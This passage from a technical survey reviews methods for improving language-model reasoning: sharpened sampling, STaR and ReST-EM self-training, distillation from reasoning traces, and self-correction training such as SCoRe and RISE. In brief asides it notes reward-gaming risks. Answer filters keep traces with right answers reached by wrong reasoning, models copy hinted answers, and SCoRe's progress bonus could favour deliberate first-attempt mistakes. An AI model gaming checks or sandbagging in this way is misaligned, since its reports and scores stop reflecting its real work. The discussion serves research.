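Each step in the sums used one of 118 single-digit calculations, and every model tested got all 118 right when given them separately. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models had failed to learn the procedure and that errors in the steps did not build up. Their test rules out bad arithmetic as the cause, but mistakes in copying a long expression or finding the next bracket to simplify could still build up.

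No one seems to have published a retest of these prompts on 2026 models. The model in *Planning with Transformers* (2026) solved every test problem after training on 500 random Blocksworld problems of each size from 5 to 40 blocks. A prompted model's failure therefore doesn't show that a transformer can't learn the task.

A low score with one prompt doesn't show what a model can do. On GSM8K, PaLM 2-L scored 71.8% with "Let's think step by step", 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together" and only 49.4% with "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step". Someone who had tried only the last prompt would have badly underestimated the model. Success is more informative. "Let's think step by step" contains nothing about the problem, so any ability it brings out must already have been in the model. If a prompt spells out an algorithm, success shows only that the model can follow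 the instructions.

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

The way a model chooses its tokens can hide ability as well. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, draw whole responses from a sharpened version of the model's distribution, in which a response y to a prompt x has probability

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto P_\theta(y\mid x)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=4$$

This has the same aim as the sharpening described earlier, but requires no training. It also differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token separately. Suppose that one opening leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, and another leads to two solutions with probability 0.3 each. At a temperature of 0.25, the openings have weights of 0.4<sup>4</sup> and 0.6<sup>4</sup>, so the model takes the first 16% of the time. Under the sharpened distribution, the weights are 0.4<sup>4</sup> and 2 × 0.3<sup>4</sup>,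 so it takes the first 61% of the time. The sharpened distribution favours openings that lead to one very likely solution over openings that lead to many less likely ones.

Nobody can list every possible response, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the relative probabilities of two responses:

1. Generate a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far, keep everything before it, and generate the rest again.
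3. Accept or reject the new version at random, with better odds the more probable it is under the sharpened distribution. A correction allows for how easily the model could have proposed each version.
4. After ten such attempts, add another block, and continue until the response is complete.

They compared this with GRPO, the explicit RL algorithm, which they applied to the same models using competition mathematics problems:

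| Model | Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| | Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| | Sharpened sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| | GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Ordinary sampling | 40.0% | 21.3% | 27.3% |
| | Low temperature | 47.8% | 58.5% | 29.3% |
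| | Sharpened sampling | 50.8% | 73.2% | 36.4% |
| | GRPO | 40.6% | 13.4% | 35.9% |

Without a reward, verifier or new data, sharpened sampling brought the Qwen model within four points of RL in mathematics. This is grade 1 evidence, unless the model's pretraining text included the output of RL-trained systems. However, low temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained. The large win over RL in code with Phi is weak evidence, because GRPO had trained on mathematics only and left that model worse at code. Sharpened sampling also kept its answers varied, and it solved more problems than GRPO when each method had several tries per problem.

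The method takes more computation than ordinary sampling, generating 8.84 times as many tokens for responses of 679 tokens, the average length in mathematics. This multiple grows in proportion to response length, so at the same settings a response of 10,000 tokens would require generating about 130 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

Several studies in 2026 made power sampling faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) avoids the repeated rewriting by estimating the sharpened probability of each next token from short trial continuations. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many candidate responses in parallel. It runs 7 to 40 times faster than the original method and did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewrites only around the points where the model is uncertain, since most other tokens would come out the same.

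A faster sampler still depends on the model giving good solutions a high probability. *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* (2026) argues that base models often do, and that the difficulty is finding those solutions. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found little benefit on harder problems when it applied Karan and Du's method to Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME, a demanding mathematics competition. On the 30 problems from 2025, the method scored 13.8%, compared with 13.3% for always taking the most likely token. On 90 earlier problems it scored 10.0%, no better than ordinary sampling. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

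Qwen3-4B-Base could solve more of these 120 problems than the scores reflect, but its own probabilities did not reliably single out the right solutions. A single ordinary attempt succeeded 10% of the time, while 16 attempts at each problem produced at least one right answer for 30% of the problems. A variant of the method that rewrote only at selected positions left the single-attempt rate at 9.8% and reduced the 16-attempt rate to 24.2%.

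## Fine-tuning on reasoning traces

Prompting and sampling methods need extra computation for every question. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces stores some of the improvement in the model's weights. The traces can come from the model itself, with a check to pick out the good ones, or from a stronger model.

### Training on a model's own solutions

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, introduced the method that later solved the parity problem. They started with GPT-J, a purely pretrained model with 6 billion parameters, and with problems that had known answers. It works as follows:

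1. Show the model a few worked solutions, then have it write its reasoning and an answer for every training problem.
2. Keep the attempts that reach the right answer.
3. For each failed problem, put the right answer in the prompt as a hint and have the model write reasoning that leads to it. If this works, keep the reasoning but delete the hint, as if the model had solved the problem unaided.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept.
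5. Go back to step 1 with the new model, and repeat until accuracy stops rising.

| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompted with worked examples | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR almost matched the 73.0% scored by a version of GPT-3 that had 30 times as many parameters and was fine-tuned on answers alone. On adding numbers of up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, while a model trained without written steps reached 76.3%. The hints let the model learn to add numbers of several lengths at once. Without them, it generally did poorly at each length until it had mastered the next shorter one.

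In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) applied a similar loop, ReST-EM, to Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. Without giving hints, they sampled 32 solutions to each competition problem in MATH and 64 programs for each problem in the coding set APPS. They kept at most ten correct ones per problem, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process. Accuracy rose by about 6 points on both tests, slightly more for the larger model than the smaller one.

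The models learned more from their own solutions than from human ones, even when both training sets covered the same 5,000 or so problems with one solution each. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because a model's own solutions are closer to what it would normally write. Extra rounds soon brought little or no benefit. On MATH, the larger model scored 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. On APPS, the second round made results worse, probably because the model was overfitting to a small set of problems.

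### Why filtering is a form of RL

The RL objective given earlier is the average reward J(θ). Its gradient shows which change to the parameters raises the reward fastest. Because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm,

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla P_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_y P_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log P_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The last sum is an average over the model's own outputs, so we can estimate it by sampling. Draw N outputs, and let the reward be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The wrong answers drop out, and if K answers are right, the estimate is

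$$\nabla J(\theta)\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\nabla\log P_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

Supervised fine-tuning on the K right answers raises their average log-probability, so its gradient is the same sum divided by K and points in the same direction. If 4 of 16 samples are right, the fine-tuning gradient is four times as large, and dividing its learning rate by four makes the two steps identical. This also holds across a set of problems if every correct answer has equal weight.

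STaR and ReST-EM start to differ from standard RL after the first step, because they take many steps on samples from an older version of the model, while standard RL keeps drawing new samples from the updated one. ReST-EM's limit of ten solutions per problem also gives easy problems less weight than they would have in the formula. Most RL algorithms compare each reward with an average, so they make right answers more likely and wrong answers less likely, whereas filtering discards the wrong answers.

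Despite these differences, filtered self-training is not an alternative to RL in principle. Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR as an approximation to a policy-gradient method, and Singh and colleagues derive their method as "expectation-maximization for reinforcement learning". A developer can fairly say that such a model was trained without a separate RL algorithm. But a developer who avoids RL because it rewards anything that passes a check has the same problem with a filter. Training for only a few rounds, and starting each from the original weights, may limit this problem.

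### Problems the model never solves

As with sharpening, a filter can keep only what the model produces. The chance of at least one success in N samples is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds:

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 16 samples | In 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 2% | 28% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6% |
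| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A problem that the model solves 2% of the time contributes nothing in 72% of batches of 16 samples, because every sample in those batches is wrong. If the model never solves a problem, no number of samples will help.

This limit can move during training, because practice on easier problems may raise the success rate on harder ones from zero. STaR without hints progressed from shorter sums to longer ones in this way. But the model must be able to solve some problems at the start. Zelikman and colleagues could not get the loop started with the smaller GPT-2, even on arithmetic. On GSM8K, GPT-J eventually trained on only 28.7% of the problems, and hints supplied 0.5%.

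### Less variety, and right answers for wrong reasons

Repeated filtering can also narrow the range of solutions. Suppose one approach accounts for 5% of a model's correct solutions to a problem. If the filter keeps ten correct solutions at random, there is about a 60% chance that none of them uses this approach. The next model may then use it less often, even though it was correct.

*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of STaR on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K and tested on six sets of harder mathematics problems. Average pass@1, the share of problems solved with a single sampled answer, rose from 11.08% to 13.02%. Average pass@64, the share for which at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct, hardly moved, from 46.30% to 46.32%, and it fell on four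 of the six sets. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but the total number it could solve had barely changed.

The researchers also had the model solve each training problem in different ways, following the advice in George Pólya's *How to Solve It*. With two solutions per problem, pass@64 rose to 47.38%, but pass@1 was 10.19%, lower than before any training.

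Fine-tuning does not always reduce variety. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, ReST-EM raised the larger PaLM 2 model's pass@k at every k they tried, though the gain was usually largest for a single attempt. Their test problems resembled the training problems, while RRV and colleagues tested on much harder ones, which may explain part of the difference.

As in the string experiments, a right answer can also follow wrong steps, and how often this happens depends on the task. A wrong step in a sum almost always leads to a wrong total, but on CommonsenseQA a guess is right one time in five. Suppose a model reasons soundly and gets the right answer on 40% of questions, and guesses on the rest. It will be right on 52%, and about 23% of the traces that pass the filter will contain unsound reasoning.

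Zelikman and colleagues found that the model sometimes wrote statements about the topic that did not support its answer. When they sampled at higher temperatures to get more data, more right answers came from wrong reasoning, and the written steps in arithmetic became nonsensical. Hints make filtering by answers even less reliable, because the model can copy the answer it was given. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that hints produced many more solutions with right answers and wrong reasoning. Filtering by answers can therefore weaken the link between a model's steps and its conclusions, which is the same effect that critics of RL feared.

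### Copying a chatbot's answers

A stronger teacher can supply solutions that the student would never find by sampling. Early attempts to use such solutions were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT answers collected from public websites and chat servers. ChatGPT had been trained with RLHF, so this is grade 3 evidence.

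Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving showed no improvement over the original models, and sometimes a decline. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after training on the broad collection, compared with ChatGPT's 31.

The imitators had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. Before training, the model wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. With the most training data, this rose to 81%, close to the 83% agreement between two separate ChatGPT answers. In one example, the imitator explained an RL algorithm with ChatGPT's layout and confident tone, but the explanation was completely wrong.

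Narrow imitation worked better, with about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions raising the larger model's score to 27. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly helps it use what it already knows. They advised against imitating a better-informed model, because the student learns to guess facts it doesn't know. *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (Snell, 2026), a thesis by one of the study's co-authors, keeps the conclusion about broad ability but adds that fine-tuning on a specific task can bring out abilities in models too weak for prompting to do so.

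### A thousand full traces

ChatGPT's answers rarely showed how it had reached them. When developers released models that wrote long chains of thought, other researchers could copy the reasoning as well as the answers. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write a reasoning trace for each. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that two smaller models could already solve, then sampled 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

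On the 2024 AIME competition, the model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The researchers then used a method they call budget forcing. When the model was about to end its reasoning, they blocked the token that would end it and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to check its work. This raised the score to 56.7%, close to its teacher model's 60.0%. Repeating the step more times eventually stopped helping, and the model could get stuck in a loop.

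The choice of examples seemed to matter more than their number. Fine-tuning on 1,000 randomly chosen traces gave a score of 36.7%, and fine-tuning on all 59,000 gave 53.3%. But these scores are very uncertain because AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Another study measured the same Qwen model at 16.7% before fine-tuning, ten points lower than Muennighoff and colleagues did.

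*LIMO* (2025) reports 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH after training on just 817 examples. It proposes that a few good demonstrations are enough if a model already has the necessary knowledge from pretraining. Muennighoff and colleagues likewise think their fine-tuning "just activates" an ability the model already had. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) restates this as evidence that reasoning ability is latent in pretrained weights.

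In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuned model did about as well as the original did when a perfect checker picked the best of 2 to 16 attempts. Models that rarely succeeded in eight attempts, such as Llama-3.1-8B, also gained little from the traces. Fine-tuning seems to have made good solutions much more likely, but mostly where the model could already produce them occasionally.

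This also helps to explain the contrast with the 2023 study. The newer student models started with far more mathematical knowledge and learned from the traces how to use it. A small set of traces could not have taught LLaMA the facts it lacked.

Larger collections followed, including 220,000 examples from the Open R1 team, 1.4 million from another group, and a third collection of 3.2 million solutions to 540,000 mathematics problems. The model trained on the third collection won a prize in the AI Mathematical Olympiad. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced their Gemini traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1 in a later version of s1, called s1.1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists s1.1 among current methods. More data still brings gains. DeepSeek's own student model, trained on 800,000 examples, scored well above s1.

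### Altering the traces

Only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces behind s1 reached the right answer, according to its researchers' own grader. To find out which parts of a trace matter, Li, Cao and colleagues took 4,618 correct traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview and damaged them in various ways. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics tests:

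| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Undamaged | 66.3% |
| Replaced by traces with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| All digits randomised | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

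Wrong answers and faulty arithmetic in the traces did little harm, but breaking the order of the reasoning removed the whole benefit. A model trained on shuffled traces learned to open with "Alternatively" or "Wait" when there was nothing yet to reconsider. The result with fully randomised digits shows that content matters too, although the study's subtitle says that only structure does. A model can apparently learn from traces with many wrong numbers as long as enough of the rest make sense.

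These results seem to conflict with the maze experiments, in which traces from the wrong maze worked as well as correct ones. Length can't explain the difference, because replacing steps in Qwen's traces barely changed their length but still left the model worse than before training. A more likely reason is that the maze models were trained from scratch, while Qwen could already reason in words and training on disconnected steps damaged that ability.

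Li, Cao and colleagues also trained the same model on short worked solutions from a public collection, and its score on a 500-problem sample of MATH fell from 84.8% to 70.4%. Training it on long traces instead raised the score to 89.2%. As in Countdown, records that included failed attempts were better training data than clean solutions.

### Two teachers, the same problems

Not every correct long trace is equally useful. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, gave about 500,000 mathematics problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They kept only traces with correct answers and made sure that both sets covered the same problems. They then trained four student models on each set and averaged their scores over five tests:

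| Student | Trained on DeepSeek-R1 | Trained on gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

The gpt-oss students did better than the DeepSeek students in every case, although their training loss was much higher, at about 0.6 compared with 0.2 to 0.3. Training for longer did not close the performance gap, and neither did tripling the maximum response length, which might have helped if the DeepSeek students were reaching the limit.

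Training loss depends on both how unpredictable the text is in itself and how far the student's predictions are from the best possible ones. Only the second measures how well the student has learned, so a lower loss doesn't always mean the student has learned more. DeepSeek's traces contained a larger share of tokens that were almost certain from the context, which lowered the average loss without teaching the student much. The losses for the two teachers were close at the words that marked a turn in the argument.

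Li, Xi and colleagues attribute the difference in test scores to how the teachers reason. The gpt-oss traces tended to follow one line of deduction to its end, while DeepSeek's often jumped to a new idea before getting far with the last one, and the students picked up these habits. When the researchers deleted random steps from the training data, the gpt-oss students became much worse but the DeepSeek students hardly changed, which suggests that many of DeepSeek's steps were redundant. Removing the DeepSeek traces that branched most often raised students' scores by up to 5.1 points on the 2025 AIME and 3.6 points on average, even though it left less training data. Failed attempts in a trace can be useful, but training on a teacher that gives up on ideas too soon teaches students to do the same.

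### Traces without an RL-trained teacher

Most teacher models in the recent studies, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, learned to reason through RL. Their students' results are therefore grade 3 and don't show whether traces from other sources would work equally well.

In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B on traces from several sources and tested it on 256 recent competition problems. They compared it with a much larger mathematics model that does not write long chains of thought.

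| Source of the traces | Number | One attempt | Vote of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, for comparison | – | 11.7% | 16.1% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| Ordinary chat model, told to think aloud | 2,499 | 12.3% | 14.8% |
| Human solvers, first version | 50 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human solvers, fourth version | 50 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Fourth version, edited by a chat model | 50 | 10.0% | 15.6% |

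Fine-tuning on 20 traces from QwQ was enough to beat the larger model. The human solvers, who were former mathematics competitors, tried hard to provide what seemed to be missing from their solutions. Over successive versions they added false starts, worked through simple cases first, and put the steps in the order in which someone might discover them, but none of these changes helped.

Du and colleagues suspect that the human solutions varied too much in style because several people wrote them. People also tend to write up a solution after finding it, so even a careful account is partly a reconstruction. QwQ also had an advantage as a teacher, because it belongs to the same model family as the student and probably writes text similar to the student's own. Fifty solutions are too few to rule out human data, and the researchers remain optimistic about it. But *Quiet-STaR* (2024) points out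 that human traces offer no clear way to solve problems harder than the annotators can solve.

Other sources of traces have not clearly done better. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) had language models write the reasoning for tasks that follow a fixed pattern, and the results matched those from ten times as many human-written examples. But RL followed the fine-tuning, so this doesn't show what imitation can do alone. Singh and colleagues trained a smaller PaLM 2 model on solutions from a larger one and got better results than with its own solutions, without a separate RL algorithm at any stage. Even the larger model scored 41.9% on MATH, compared with 93.0% for s1 on 500 problems from the same test. Most of that difference comes from the starting models, since Qwen scored 84.0% before s1's training. These results leave open whether traces produced without RL could improve a strong modern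 model as much as s1's traces did.

Du and colleagues also tried to create traces that include recovery from mistakes. They gave a chat model one wrong and one right solution to the same problem and prompted it to merge them into a single account of an error and its correction. Training on 4,953 of these traces gave a score of 11.1%, slightly below the larger model's. The researchers judged the added reflection superficial. Because the chat model was given the right solution, it never had to find the mistake.

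## Fine-tuning on corrected attempts

A simpler kind of training example than Du and colleagues' merged accounts keeps the two attempts separate. It consists of a problem x, a first attempt y<sub>1</sub> that contains a mistake, and a better attempt y<sub>2</sub>. For 983 × 43, the first attempt could be the draft that ends in 42,279 and the second the one that ends in 42,269. Fine-tuning then minimises

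$$-\log P_\theta(y_2\mid x,\,y_1)$$

A first attempt paired with its correction is the shortest possible improvement sequence. Researchers often leave the first attempt out of the loss so that the model doesn't learn to make the mistake. The strictest test of a model's ability to correct itself is intrinsic self-correction, where the model gets no feedback on whether its first attempt was right.

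### Second attempts on MATH

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, ran this test with Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, the set of competition problems. Between the two attempts, an instruction told the model that there might be an error and asked it to rewrite the solution. The researchers built training data from the model's own output in two ways:

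- **STaR.** The model attempts and revises each problem, and the training set keeps only the records in which a wrong answer became right. They ran three rounds of this.
- **Paired SFT.** A wrong answer from the model is followed by a right answer to the same problem, which the model produced separately. They ran one round.

They also tried adding correct-to-correct pairs, in which both attempts are right, to teach the model not to change a correct answer. All of this is at least grade 2, because an answer checker selected the data.

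| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | −14.2 | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with correct pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Paired SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Paired SFT with correct pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns give shares of all problems. Training with STaR made revision more harmful. Every training example turned a wrong answer into a right one, so the model had no examples of leaving a correct answer unchanged.

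Paired SFT's large improvement over the untrained model came almost entirely from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. It did this 12.2 percentage points less often than the untrained model, but changed wrong answers to right ones only 0.8 points more often. It corrected about 11% of its wrong first attempts, compared with about 10% for the untrained model.

Including the correct-to-correct pairs stopped the model trained with STaR from changing right answers to wrong ones, but also halved the number of wrong answers it corrected. With paired SFT, the model trained on these pairs made no corrections at all.

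Kumar and colleagues also measured how much text changed between attempts. The untrained model sometimes rewrote large parts of a solution, but the fine-tuned models mostly made small edits or none. This was less true of STaR without correct pairs, which clearly still edited its answers, since it changed a quarter of them from right to wrong or the reverse.

In the most informative test, the researchers periodically asked a paired-SFT model during its training to correct stored first attempts from the original model and first attempts it had just written itself. It got better at correcting the stored attempts, even slightly on problems outside the training set, but became much worse at correcting its own.

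The same thing happened with programs. After paired SFT, Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%. But when it revised its own programs, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points, whereas before fine-tuning such revisions had raised accuracy by 3.0 points.

### Distribution shift and collapse

Kumar and colleagues attribute these results to two failures. The first is distribution shift. The stored mistakes come from the model before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning also changes the model's first attempts. Suppose the original model often forgot to carry and the new one seldom does. Its remaining errors might be misread digits, and a large collection of corrected carries would not help with misreadings.

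The second failure is that the model learns not to correct its first attempt. On the problems it has practised, a model can do equally well by improving on its first attempt or by giving the best possible answer immediately and then repeating it. The second strategy is easier to learn, but only the first would help with a mistake on a new problem.

Training on fresh attempts from the current model removes the distribution shift but doesn't prevent the collapse. Kumar and colleagues showed this by using ordinary RL to reward correct second attempts. Both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon learned to usually keep its first answer.

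RL also needs some existing ability to build on. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes models that reasoned poorly in Korean. RL did not teach them to correct themselves in Korean, and it did not improve their Korean reasoning much.

### A reward for progress

Kumar and colleagues' own method, SCoRe, is explicit RL in two stages. The first rewards correct second attempts, while a strong KL penalty keeps first attempts close to those of the original model. The model therefore can't succeed just by answering better the first time. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress:

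$$\text{bonus}=\alpha\,(r_2-r_1)$$

Here r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. With α = 2, the total reward is 2 for two right answers, 3 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, and −1 for a right answer followed by a wrong one. These totals would favour a deliberate mistake in the first attempt, but that did not happen in the experiments, where first attempts on MATH improved.

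After this training, accuracy on MATH was 60.0% on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second, a gain of 4.4 points from correction. First-attempt accuracy rose by 7.4 points with training, which contributed more to the final score than correction did. The paper's headline figure of 15.6 points is the difference between the 4.4-point gain and the 11.2 points the model lost on its second attempt before training. On the programming test HumanEval, the second attempt scored 12.2 points higher than the first.

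Replacing the RL algorithm in the second stage with STaR gave 56.2% before correction and 58.4% after. This 2.2-point gain was larger than that of any purely supervised version, but the model had already been through the first stage of RL.

### Planting mistakes

If the problem is that stored mistakes differ from the model's own, a program might be able to generate mistakes that are similar enough. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. The idea comes from self-driving research, where a policy trained only on good driving drifted towards the edge of its lane. Its developers fixed this by shifting the camera position at random during training and teaching the policy to steer back.

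For multiplication, the researchers first studied what kinds of errors fine-tuned models made, then inserted similar errors into a fifth of the worked solutions. One solution contains the correct step 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252. The altered version has a carry error that gives 106,252, followed by a line marking the mistake and a line with the correct sum. The loss covered those two lines but not the error. These data are grade 1, because a program wrote them and individual examples were not selected by score.

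The imitation errors were realistic. In 10,000 tries per case, the program exactly reproduced at least 95% of a sample of the models' real errors. Even so, the three small models tested gained less than 5 points in multiplication. In Sudoku, two of them gained about 10 points and the third gained nothing.

To see why, the researchers cut solutions off just after an error and had the model continue from there. The real errors came from an otherwise identical model trained only on error-free solutions.

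| Model and task | Measure | Planted errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Noticed | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | Noticed | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Noticed | 94% | 8% |

Sometimes a model wrote that it had made a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step. This suggests a problem that better coverage can't solve. A planted error appears where the model would probably have got the step right, so the model can detect it by comparing the text with its own answer. A real error is already the model's best guess in that context, so it tends to make the same guess when it tries again. The models missed most of their real errors in Sudoku, even though checking a move is much easier than finding one.

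*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tests Llama-3.1-8B while disturbing its internal activations so that its answers stray from the topic. Fine-tuning on examples of recovery made the model start again more often, but a new start was no more likely to improve the answer. The disturbance continued during the second try, which may have limited how good any correction could be.

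### Correcting the current model's attempts

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive Introspection*, collected the mistakes from the learner itself and updated the collection as it changed. Their method, RISE, treats a single problem as a conversation of several turns:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on conversations from a stronger model, so that it learns the format.
2. Have the current model attempt each problem several times in a row. After each attempt, a fixed message says that the response is not correct and asks for another.
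3. For each attempt, find a better one to serve as the training target. It comes either from a stronger model or from the best of 16 new samples from the learner.
4. Fine-tune on these targets, with the learner's own failed attempts left in the prompt, and give more weight to targets with a higher reward.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new model.

This is close to DAgger, in which an expert says what to do next in situations the learner got itself into, but here the expert supplies a whole new attempt instead of the next step of a flawed one. When the learner supplies its own targets, the method omits step 1.

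The table below shows results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The score after five turns is based on the majority answer over all five attempts, so part of any gain comes from voting. For a fairer comparison, the last column gives the score from a vote over five independent first attempts by the same model.

| Model | Source of better attempts | First attempt | Five turns | Vote of five first attempts |
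|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | No training | 10.5% | 11.1% | 22.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | Step 1 only | 32.9% | 39.2% | 45.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | Stronger model, two rounds | 37.3% | 55.0% | 51.0% |
| Mistral 7B | No training | 33.7% | 39.0% | 49.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Stronger model, one round | 35.3% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Itself, one round | 36.8% | 39.5% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | No training | 45.3% | 52.5% | 69.7% |
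| Llama 3 8B | Itself, one round | 65.6% | 73.8% | 80.7% |

With a stronger model's help, five turns improved Llama 2 by 17.7 points and Mistral by 23.9, beating the independent vote by 4 and 8.6 points. So these models benefited from their earlier attempts beyond getting extra chances to guess. Without that help, Llama 3 gained 8.2 points and Mistral gained 2.7 (which the paper prints as 6.6), and the independent vote did better for both models. Qu and colleagues had the resources for only one round of the self-taught version and expect it to need many more.

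The second row of the table shows that after step 1, when Llama 2 had learned only from another model's conversations, five turns still did worse than the independent vote. Five turns beat the vote once the training data included Llama 2's own mistakes. In a separate comparison, training on responses to the learner's own attempts also worked better than training on expert data alone. Pure imitation lowered the training loss, but the improvement did not carry over to new problems. Qu and colleagues say that imitating another model's corrections isn't enough because that model makes different mistakes, and because even strong commercial models were poor at correcting themselves, which left few good corrections to copy.

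Training on a right answer worked better when several failed attempts came before it as context than when it directly followed the question. Some of the learned skill carried over to other problems. Llama 2 trained on MATH gained 13.3 points over five turns on GSM8K, but after training on GSM8K it gained almost nothing on the harder MATH problems.

### Whether weighting by reward is still imitation

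RISE multiplies the loss on each target by a weight that grows exponentially with the target's reward. Qu and colleagues call this weighted supervised learning, but they also describe the whole method as an "iterative RL recipe". A derivation in *DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that both descriptions are fair.

Suppose we want a model p that earns a high reward R but stays close to a reference model p<sub>ref</sub>. The usual RL objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the two. If we could choose any distribution at all over attempts τ, the best one would be

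$$p^*(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Supervised training on samples from p* would teach a model to match p*. We can't sample from it directly, but we can sample from the reference model and give each attempt the weight

$$w(\tau)=\frac{p^*(\tau)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}=\frac{e^{R(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Weighted supervised training therefore has the same ideal solution as RL with a KL penalty, provided the model can represent it. With β = 0.1, the value Mu and colleagues use, an attempt with a reward of 1 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with a reward of 0, so weighting is almost the same as filtering.

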